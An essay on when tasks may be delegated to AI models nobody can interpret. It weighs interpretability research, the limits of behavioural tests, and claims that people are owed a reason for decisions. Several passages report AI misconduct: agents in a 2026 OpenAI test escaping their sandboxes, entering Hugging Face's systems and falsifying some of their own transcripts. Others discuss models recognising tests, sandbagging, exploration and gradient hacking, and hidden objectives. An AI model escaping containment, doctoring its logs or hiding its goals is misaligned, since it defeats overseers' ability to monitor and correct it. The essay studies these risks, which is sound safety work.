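# Deciding which tasks may be delegated to AI models nobody can interpret

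## Delegating to a model nobody can interpret

Delegating to an AI model means giving it a task and the authority to carry it out. Companies and hospitals already delegate to large models, which write software, advise doctors and run computer systems. Nobody can yet fully explain how such a model arrives at its outputs, not even the people who built it and have access to every number in it. How much this matters depends on the task. Some tasks may be safe to delegate anyway, while others may have to wait until somebody understands the model better.

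### Readable numbers, unreadable computation

A large language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. The largest models have trillions of weights. To produce a reply, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each step is plain arithmetic, and anyone who has the weights can repeat it.

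In ordinary software, a programmer decides what each part should do and writes it down. Nobody does this for the weights in a neural network. They start out random. Training runs the network on an example, measures how far its prediction was from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes a rule for spotting a tumour or refusing a loan. If the network ends up with such a rule, it lies somewhere across millions of weights that have their values only because those values lowered the error.

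Reading the weights one at a time does not recover the rule. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes two obstacles. First, a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, often takes part in several unrelated computations. Second, even with a perfect list of the features that a network uses, some features would appear to be connected only because they all pass through the same narrow channel. The researchers call these connections interference weights, and they either do nothing for the model's behaviour or slightly harm it. Somebody reading the weights would find large ones that appear to have a function but don't.

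A model is uninterpreted if nobody can explain its computation well enough to predict its behaviour in new situations, even though anyone with access can read its numbers. Publishing the weights, as many developers do, does not make a model interpreted.

### What counts as understanding

Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of the internal computation that produces a model's behaviour, not just of the behaviour itself. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results from the AI company's interpretability team, contains a small example. Researchers gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. The model might have become unable to identify the right answer, or it might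 have reasoned its way to withholding it. The team traced the computation and found that internal signals for harm and for refusal combined to turn the network's attention away from the correct option. When they turned down a single refusal signal, accuracy rose to 93 percent. This made their explanation more than plausible, because they had changed the cause they identified and got the behaviour it predicted.

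To explain a decision after the model has made it, someone can vary the inputs (a higher income, a shorter credit history), record how the output changes and fit a short formula to the changes. The formula describes how the output varied near that one case. It does not reveal the model's computation, because quite different computations could produce the same variations.

Newer methods do look inside the model, but they raise a version of the same problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to turn the original's internal state into text and another copy to rebuild the state from that text. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true texts, but the texts still became more informative. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they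 pointed to cases where the model registered that it was being evaluated but didn't write this, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of this line of work, objects that nobody can trace which part of the internal state led to a given explanation, and that the translating model can make up what it reports. The texts are therefore good leads that somebody still has to check.

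A short scoring rule raises none of these difficulties. A clinic might give two points for smoking, one for age over 60 and three for an earlier heart attack, and refer everyone with four points or more. Anybody can work out the score by hand, and the rule itself is the mechanism that produces it. People call such models interpretable too, which raises the question of whether engineers could build large ones in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by the company's interpretability team, mentions some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable ones.

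A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, reads like an explanation, and people who monitor models learn a good deal from it. But it is an output of the same unexplained computation that produces the answer. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) uses a break-in of July 2026 to distinguish reading a model's output from reading its internal state. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sealed environments and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete those transcripts, and that roughly 7 percent of the ones it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. As far as the published reports show, nobody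 read the model's internal state. There are also signs that written reasoning is becoming less informative as models improve.

### Four grades of understanding

Arguments about whether a task requires understanding the model tend to go wrong because people have different amounts of understanding in mind. The following scale, developed for this report, sorts knowledge of a model's internals by how extensive it is.

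- Grade 0 is none. People have the model's outputs, its test scores and perhaps its written reasoning, but nothing about the computation behind them.
- Grade 1 is the true basis of a single decision: what inside the model led it to refuse this applicant or flag this scan.
- Grade 2 is evidence about one property of the model, such as whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, or whether it has an objective that its developers did not intend.
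- Grade 3 is an account of the model that predicts its behaviour in new situations.

People may know a lot about how a grade 0 model behaves, for example from ten years of recorded results. The grades are also not strictly cumulative. A monitor may give good evidence of whether a model recognises tests but not help explain why it turned down one applicant. Anthropic's experiment with the 129 questions belongs at grade 1, or perhaps a little above, since the same cause held across a whole set of questions. No large language model has reached grade 3, which the clinic's scoring rule has by construction.

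### Interpretability in December 2026

Interpretability research seeks a mechanistic understanding of trained models. Its early ambition was close to grade 3. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that Elhage and colleagues, in a founding paper of the field, aimed to reverse-engineer a network's computation as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program, and perhaps even to anticipate the safety problems of models not yet built.

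Two of the leading teams have since made that aim a lower priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had shifted from complete reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. It was disappointed by the results of work toward the more ambitious goal, including its own, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models acting as agents in complex environments. Much of its effort in 2024 had gone into sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into a longer list of simpler features. The team had predicted that a detector built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. Experiments can also be hard to interpret because of self-repair, in which other parts of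 a network compensate when a researcher disables one part. Google DeepMind does not rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time.

Its main example of the practical approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but in over 80 percent of them it also stated a suspicion that it was being tested. Researchers then suppressed directions in the model's internal state that seemed to carry this suspicion. Suppressing some of these directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8 or 9 percent, though most settings stayed between 0 and 5 percent. Suppressing random directions had no such effect. Henry adds that even the highest rate was no worse than the predecessor model's, which was about 11 percent. Google DeepMind stresses that the method worked even though the researchers had a highly incomplete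 understanding of what was going on. In the terms used here, they had grade 2, because they corrected a misleading result about one property while the rest of the model stayed as opaque as before.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had aimed to understand networks fully. It now favours work likely to affect safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months, above all finding the causes of misbehaviour in real systems and catching problems that a model does not put into words. Anthropic already uses monitors that read models' internal states in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) similarly lists probes of internal activity as the bottom layer of the company's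 monitoring, beneath a reviewing model, an investigating agent and further automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find.

Some researchers think the pessimism is premature. In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offered the working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks were never as tangled as the field believed. A neuron can act in a positive or a negative direction, and he counts each direction as a separate pole. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. By contrast, a project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support for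 his hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

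Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, their number is still a problem. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the count rose about twentyfold. So each neuron may be easy to describe, but the number somebody must follow to explain a single word keeps growing as models get larger. Labeling every neuron also wouldn't tell us what the model will do with an unfamiliar request and a set of passwords. Cammarata's work makes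 grade 3 look more attainable than it did a year ago, but nobody has attained it for a large model.

### Delegation, tools and advice

From here on, delegation also requires that a person or institution stay answerable for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it more broadly, as a sequence of decisions about allocating a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The narrower definition keeps accountability with people because a model cannot pay damages or lose a licence.

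Someone who delegates a task to a model gives it a goal and leaves at least some of the steps to it. This differs from using a tool, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a column, where the person decides each step and the tool carries it out. Tomašev and colleagues likewise assume that a delegated task is too complex for a simple software routine.

Advice leaves the decision with the person who receives it. A doctor who reads a model's suggestion, looks at the scan and writes her own report has taken advice. Advice can turn into delegation without anyone choosing it. If the same doctor starts signing two hundred reports a day without opening the scans, the model is making the decisions, even if the hospital still calls this advice.

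### Why the use case is the thing to authorise

Somebody can sensibly authorise or refuse a use case, meaning one task done by one model in one setting under named safeguards. Whether a model is safe in general has no single answer, because the same model can be asked to draft a birthday poem or given the administrator's password to a hospital network. *Technical primer* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, makes the general point that the potential harm from an agent's mistakes grows with its access and with the stakes of the task.

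The definition of a use case should include its safeguards. After the July break-in, OpenAI reported that the system it uses in deployment to monitor written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the system was not running on this test. Running the same test on the same model with the monitor on would have been a different use case, with a different risk. For the same reason, an approval lapses when the owner switches to a new model or gives the existing one new permissions.

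There is a case for judging models as well. If a model had a hidden objective, it would have that objective in every setting, so it makes sense to gather grade 2 evidence once and use it in each decision. That evidence cannot settle a decision alone, because the harm a hidden objective could do depends on what the model is permitted to access or change and on who would notice.

Five tasks serve as running examples:

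- A model writes proofs of mathematical theorems in a formal language, and a proof checker, a program that tests every step against the rules of logic, accepts or rejects them.
- A model reads hospital scans and reports which patients show signs of disease.
- A model decides which applicants get a loan from a bank.
- A model runs a company's servers, with permission to install software, change settings and delete data.
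- A model does alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, on the model that will succeed it.

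## Why some tasks may require understanding of the model

The argument for making some tasks wait has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests of behaviour cannot settle how a model acts in rare or untested situations, or how it acts in real use if it can recognise a test.
2. In some tasks, one failure of this kind is intolerable.
3. Understanding the mechanism behind the behaviour would close the gap that tests leave.
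4. Those tasks must therefore wait until somebody understands the model.

The conclusion follows only with the further assumption that nothing else would close the gap or make the failure tolerable. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers cannot predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out, because nobody understands a model's mechanisms. Talking to a model does little to reveal deceit, he wrote, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He added that businesses keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they can't put limits on its errors, and a few errors could do great harm. He proposed a check, similar to a brain scan, that would probably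 find a tendency to deceive or to seek power. He bet that interpretability would get that far within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Very powerful systems might arrive before interpretability was ready, and he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work."

Amodei opposed any law mandating such scans, at least at that stage, because it wasn't clear what the law should require companies to do. With 2027 weeks away, Anthropic's monitors are still only a secondary defence.

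### What tests of behaviour can settle

A test covers only situations that somebody thought of and could set up. A model may read thousands of ordinary scans correctly, yet its testers may not know how it would read a scan of a patient with two rare diseases and a metal implant. More testing helps, but there is a statistical limit to how rare a failure it can rule out.

A different problem arises if the model may adjust its behaviour to the test. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to another computer, from alignment evaluations, which test under what circumstances it would try. He thinks that tests of behaviour can show what a model could do, but probably not when it would try to do it.

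Hubinger's reason is that training tends to remove any habit of failing on purpose. Suppose testers suspect that a model is hiding what it knows about biological weapons. They can write a set of multiple-choice questions, divide it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Whenever the model answers wrongly in training, it is adjusted towards the right answer. To keep failing on purpose, it would have to influence how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. Hubinger expects this to be too difficult even for models well beyond human ability, unless somebody gives them an unusual advantage such as write access to their own weights.

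This method needs examples of correct answers. If people can grade answers but not write them, testers have to use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A model can undermine this by never attempting the behaviour being tested, which is called exploration hacking. Training then has no successes to reward, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

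Training a model doesn't show what it would do by default. If testers train a model to copy itself and it succeeds, they learn that it can, but not whether it would have tried without the training. They also can't train it to reveal the truth, because a model that only pretends to be honest gives the same answers as an honest one, so training finds no error to correct. The remaining option is to put the model in a tempting situation and watch what it does, which works only if the model isn't trying to mislead the testers.

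Hubinger therefore proposed in 2023 that developers should have to demonstrate how well they understand their model and why training produced it, in addition to running behavioural tests. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. Capability tests would be enough for a model that couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, but a model that might be able to would also require good evidence about whether it would try. At the time he thought that most models were still too weak to need such evidence, a view that has been harder to defend since the break-in of July 2026.

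He also admitted that nobody knew how to prove understanding. He named the assumption on which each of the other kinds of evaluation depends, but for evaluations of understanding he put three question marks. One candidate was causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace the parts of a computation that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour persists. But an explanation that treats every part of the model as relevant always passes, because it leaves nothing to replace. It is hard to make understanding a gate (a condition that must be met before anyone may use a model for a task) when nobody can measure it.

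### Models that recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites the main result, an AUC of 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro against 0.92 for humans. No other model in the study did better overall, but scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

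*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, some from the kinds of test that companies now use before a release. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. Google's score rose from 0.76 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trend within this study is clear enough, but its scores are not comparable with those from the earlier study, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the older transcripts.

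The measurements depend on the method used. The choice of questions changed a model's score by up to 0.08. Which model had written a transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings, since every model tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models to be real use. More importantly, both studies asked the models directly, so they show whether a model can recognise a test but not whether it would think of this unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models recognise unasked. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

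The best evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour is the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, in which the model misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspicion that it was being tested. According to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite, the share of tests in which the model's output expressed this suspicion rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

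Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, but Hubinger doubts that this will be enough. A model that misbehaves only when it is safe to do so could treat everything as a test until it saw something no tester could fake. His example, taken from the researcher Paul Christiano, is the factorisation of a particular 617-digit number. Anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying, but testers have no practical way of finding them. A sufficiently cautious model could therefore avoid being caught without an AUC of 1. But a model that cautious would also behave well in nearly all real use, so the danger would be concentrated in a few unusual situations.

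Premise 1 is therefore well supported for what a model would choose to do, but much less so for what it can do.

### Tasks in which one failure is too many

Premise 2 applies to few of the five running examples. If a model writes a false proof, the proof checker rejects it, which wastes only some computing time. A missed tumour is terrible for the patient, but radiologists also miss tumours, and hospitals have always had to judge them by how often it happens. A bank's mistaken refusals can be judged the same way, unless they follow a pattern that the bank would have to answer for. In these cases the failure rate matters, and one more failure does not change the decision to delegate.

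Servers are different, because a single command can delete a company's data along with the backups. But this is intolerable only if the model has permission to delete the backups and nobody keeps a copy elsewhere. Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends partly on the safeguards, which is another reason to authorise use cases rather than models. Good safeguards can bring a task closer to a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions do little harm and people can find and correct errors before they add up.

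Alignment research is the hardest of the five to make safe in this way. A model with a hidden objective could steer the work so that its successor had the same objective, without any single result looking wrong. People would then rely on a compromised successor to help them notice the next failure.

### Would understanding close the gap?

Finding information inside a model does not ensure that the model can be made to act on it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They gave two small open models 400 patient messages. A panel of physicians had judged that 144 of these described a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1 percent. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier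 that reads a model's internal state, to separate the hazardous messages from the harmless ones. The probe reached an AUC of 0.982. They subtracted the model's detection rate from the probe's AUC and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the information in the model's internal state and its output.

The true gap is probably much smaller. An AUC measures how well the probe ranks pairs of messages, while 45.1 percent is the share of hazards the model caught, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. The researchers also counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained certain key words, and a better list of words raised the share from 45.1 to 72.9 percent. The choice of messages probably raised the probe's score as well. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 of the hazards, while the other 200 were real messages from patients and included only 12 hazards. A probe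 that could only tell the two sources apart would score an AUC of about 0.83.

The attempts to correct the model are more informative. Basu and colleagues tried four methods:

- In Qwen, a sparse autoencoder turned up 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to the levels they had when the model caught a hazard corrected none of its 79 misses.
- The second model, Steerling-8B, routes its computation through a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts. Adjusting the hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers, and adjusting random concepts worked about as well.
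- Another method looked for the layer of Qwen where caught and missed hazards differed most, and shifted the internal state there. At its strongest setting it corrected 16 misses and spoiled 5 of Qwen's 65 correct answers.
- The most successful method pushed Qwen's internal state hard in the direction that separated the hazards it had caught from those it had missed. It corrected 19 misses and spoiled 4 correct answers, which left 60 hazards undetected.

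These were small models, and the researchers had only 400 messages to train the sparse autoencoder on. Still, the results count against the hope that people who find the relevant knowledge inside a model will be able to fix its behaviour. They count much less against using that knowledge to detect likely errors. Basu and colleagues suggest that a probe could flag doubtful cases for a person to review, which would not require changing the model. The study also cannot show that complete understanding would fail to help, because the researchers had only grade 2 evidence. With a grade 3 account of Qwen, they could have predicted which hazards it would miss.

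In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda questions whether interpretability is more reliable than behavioural testing. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He still accepts that a capable deceptive model could fake good behaviour, and that faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he thinks people who favour interpretability for this reason are making an "isolated demand for rigor", because they reject behavioural tests as unreliable without asking whether interpretability is any better. Interpretability tools also make errors, even when the model isn't hiding anything.

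Proving that a model has no mechanism for deception is particularly difficult, because a researcher who finds none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether ruling it out would take understanding 90 percent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. In the discussion below his essay, one reader suggested running only the part that people understand. Another replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation so far accounted for more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny part of a model it covered.

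Nanda doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural tests to provide high reliability against AI far more intelligent than people. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He isn't certain of this, because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. For the powerful but less extreme systems that will come first, he recommends combining several imperfect methods that fail in different ways. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking. He also called himself a convert to probes, which are simple, boring and effective.

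How much understanding premise 3 requires depends on which gap in premise 1 it is meant to close. Grade 1, the true basis of a single decision, closes neither gap. It explains one case after the fact, which matters mainly to the person affected and to whoever has to correct the error. Grade 2 could be enough for the problem of recognised tests, where developers need evidence that the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Ruling out a hidden objective also requires grade 2, but developers then have to show that no such objective exists, so Nanda's difficulty applies in full.

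Only grade 3 understanding predicts what a model will do in rare and untested situations. If premise 3 means grade 3, it is true almost by definition, but it isn't much help while no large model has reached that grade. Requiring grade 3 would hold up the affected tasks indefinitely, whereas researchers can already produce some of the evidence needed for grade 2.

### The open-box fallacy

Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model can reveal faults that tests miss, but they reject making such mechanistic evidence decisive in general. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for treating it as a condition of deployment. They think understanding a model is unnecessary if somebody can check its outputs independently, and not enough if nobody monitors the system, answers for it, hears appeals or can withdraw it.

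The first half of this is easy to accept for mathematical proofs, because once the proof checker has accepted a proof, it makes no difference how the model found it. The clinic's scoring rule from the previous section illustrates the second half. Everybody understands the rule completely, but a clinic could still apply it to the wrong patients, or keep using it for years after better evidence had come in, because understanding the rule doesn't make anyone responsible for noticing these problems.

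Konrad and colleagues also argue that competence at one task is weak evidence of competence at a similar one. In a field experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better work on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without AI to find the correct solution to one complex management problem. Konrad and colleagues conclude that institutions should authorise particular uses of a model, under conditions they combine into a standard called Verification Coverage.

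They rely on the 53-point gap to show that understanding doesn't bring control, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Their main point doesn't depend on the gap, because even a perfect explanation of a model wouldn't settle who is responsible for using it.

They concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that mechanistic evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. They would also refuse to authorise autonomous use in any domain where nobody has a plausible way to check the results, though a model could still support the decisions of a named, accountable person. In effect, they accept the conclusion of the four-step argument for a smaller set of tasks. That set may well include a model's alignment research on its own successor, where a hidden objective would do the most damage and much of the output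 is hard to check. The remaining disagreement is about how many other tasks belong in the set, which depends on how well checking, monitoring and the other substitutes work.

### Surgeons, aspirin and aircraft

The same critics point out that society has always relied on people and treatments it doesn't understand. Konrad and colleagues observe that nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's brain before licensing her. The licence depends on evidence that she is competent in a defined role. Afterwards, others monitor her results, patients can sue her, and a board can take away her licence.

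Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard compared with human ones. People explain their decisions by citing what they believed and wanted, not the processes in their brains, and the reasons they give are often rationalisations after the event. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if such reasons are good enough from a person, the same kind should be good enough from an algorithm.

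In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London compared uninterpretable models with drugs. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood after half a century of use. London called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", because the lost accuracy would harm patients' health.

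These comparisons are a good argument against banning opaque systems altogether, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge, but they are less convincing for the tasks in the four-step argument. A drug trial is informative because aspirin works the same way inside the trial as outside it, whereas a model that can recognise a test may behave differently when it is not being tested.

A surgeon also knows when she is taking an exam, and may be more careful that day. Licensing works despite this because she has a career to lose and because medicine has long experience of how surgeons go wrong. A model has no licence or savings to lose, so the threat of losing them can only influence the company or hospital that uses it.

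Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are as opaque as AI but argues that their opacity is safer. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments and work much alike, so their hidden processes produce a familiar range of mistakes. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for very different purposes. Hill thinks that if new kinds of humans appeared at that rate, nobody should entrust decisions to them either. On this view, the higher standard for AI doesn't depend on its not being human. The standard would also relax as people gained experience with a stable system, but that doesn't help with models that companies replace every few months.

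Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks our reliance on AI should be compared with the way people rely on experts, not with ordinary human judgement. Most people can't follow the reasoning of an epidemiologist or a structural engineer, but they are right to defer to it, often when the stakes are highest. For Ross, transparency is mainly a way to establish that a process deserves trust, and other ways may work just as well. But another engineer can check an engineer's calculations and find mistakes, whereas nobody can yet do this for a large model's computation.

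Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply to Zerilli and colleagues with the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. On a Lion Air flight in late 2018, a faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and its stability software pushed the nose down until the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons would be that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation is useless for preventing the next crash, because engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign an algorithm but not a brain, so they bear more responsibility for how the algorithm works and should hold it to a higher standard.

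The example also supports the other side, because engineers had designed the stability software and an account of how it worked was available before the crash, yet the crash still happened. *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists several further explanations for that crash and a second one in early 2019, including pressure to keep up with Airbus, Boeing's lack of transparency about the new software and inadequate monitoring by the American aviation regulator. The argument also doesn't transfer easily to large neural networks, because their general design is public knowledge but the computation they learn is not. Researchers can run an exact copy of a network a thousand times or switch off one of its internal signals, which they can't do with a surgeon. This gives them more opportunity to understand the network, but they don't yet understand it well enough.

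Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with a model's output, not only on the model's accuracy. Doctors often reject advice from an algorithm that seems opaque to them, even after seeing it perform well, so a less accurate model that they understand could lead to better decisions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a doctor alone is right in 80 percent of cases. If an opaque model is right in 95 percent but she follows it only half the time, she is right in 87.5 percent overall (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80). If a simpler model is right in 90 percent and she follows it nine times out of ten because she understands it, she is right in 89 percent (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80).

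They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for much medical data. Where there is one, the argument about reluctant doctors applies when the model advises a doctor. If the hospital delegates the decision to the model and no doctor has to be persuaded, London's point about accuracy mostly still holds.

### A thousand clinics with one model

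Surgeons and models also differ in how their errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have their own doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1 percent chance of misreading a certain rare case. If the case turns up once at every clinic, about 10 doctors will misread it. The chance that more than 20 will is below 0.2 percent.

Now suppose that all 1,000 clinics use the same model, which has a 0.5 percent chance of having a flaw that makes it misread this case. The expected number of misreadings is 5 (1,000 × 0.005), half as many as before. But there is a 99.5 percent chance that every clinic reads the case correctly and a 0.5 percent chance that all 1,000 misread it.

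If every misreading does the same harm, regardless of the others, the model is still the better choice because it causes fewer of them on average. That changes when people depend on one another to catch mistakes. A patient who sees two of the doctors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting two wrong readings (0.01 × 0.01). If she instead goes to two clinics that share the model, she gets the same reading twice, so her chance is 1 in 200, or 50 times higher. The flaw is also harder to discover. If 10 doctors disagree with 990 others, someone may well start asking questions, but a thousand identical readings look like a consensus. A flaw shared across servers could take down many companies on the same day, including those that would normally help the others recover.

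The calculation exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so their errors aren't independent. Once somebody finds a flaw in a shared model, a single update can fix it at all 1,000 clinics, while retraining 1,000 doctors would take years. Clinics could also spread the risk by using different models, although models trained on similar data may have similar flaws.

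Shared failure also makes understanding more valuable. Neuroscientists who spent years working out how one surgeon makes decisions would learn only about that surgeon. Grade 2 evidence about a shared model applies wherever the same version is in use, so one investigation covers all 1,000 clinics. Licensing boards can reasonably do without a theory of each surgeon's brain, but that doesn't settle how much understanding of a model a regulator should require when 1,000 clinics rely on it.

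## Decisions for which people are owed a reason

Even if a bank's model predicted perfectly who would repay a loan, an applicant whom the bank refused could ask why. Knowing that the model is never wrong would not tell her what to do differently, or whether the bank had used information about her that it should not have used.

So far, the reason for understanding a model has been to prevent harm. This applicant has a different complaint. An institution that makes an important decision about someone may owe that person the reason, even if the decision is correct. This suggests a need for grade 1 understanding, which is knowledge of the true basis of a single decision.

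### What people can do with a reason

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers, and the school system used its scores to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the scores. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested, tried and executed without learning the charge.

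Her argument starts from an interest that she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence the rules, adapt one's behaviour to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. People who don't know the rules can do none of this. The interest matters most when institutions such as courts, employers and lenders have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. It supports a right to explanation only if explanations protect it better than the alternatives do and impose burdens that everyone could reasonably accept.

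One alternative is to give people evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what a red score implied. They would have needed to know why the employer thought the test was relevant.

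Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe it to people to disclose their general rules, the reasons for those rules, and what people usually have to do to satisfy them. She does not ask for the causal history of each decision. One of her examples is an Australian government algorithm that looked for benefit overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six, the algorithm would assign her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income and claimed benefits. Once she knew the rule, she could see the mistake without anyone tracing how the system processed her file.

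*No right to an explanation*, however, argues that in most cases people have no moral right to an explanation, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. A legislature can still create a legal right, but it then has to decide what a satisfactory explanation contains.

### A demand on decisions

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, accepts that some decisions require an explanation but objects to making this a requirement on AI. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but accepts "I don't know" if she suddenly starts dancing. Whether she owes an explanation depends on what she did, so it would be odd to require that children be explicable in general. A bank can likewise use an opaque model to flag suspicious card payments, because the customer then confirms or denies the payment herself. Refusing a loan requires an explanation whoever or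 whatever decides, so Robbins would not let an opaque model do it. His position fits well with authorising use cases rather than models.

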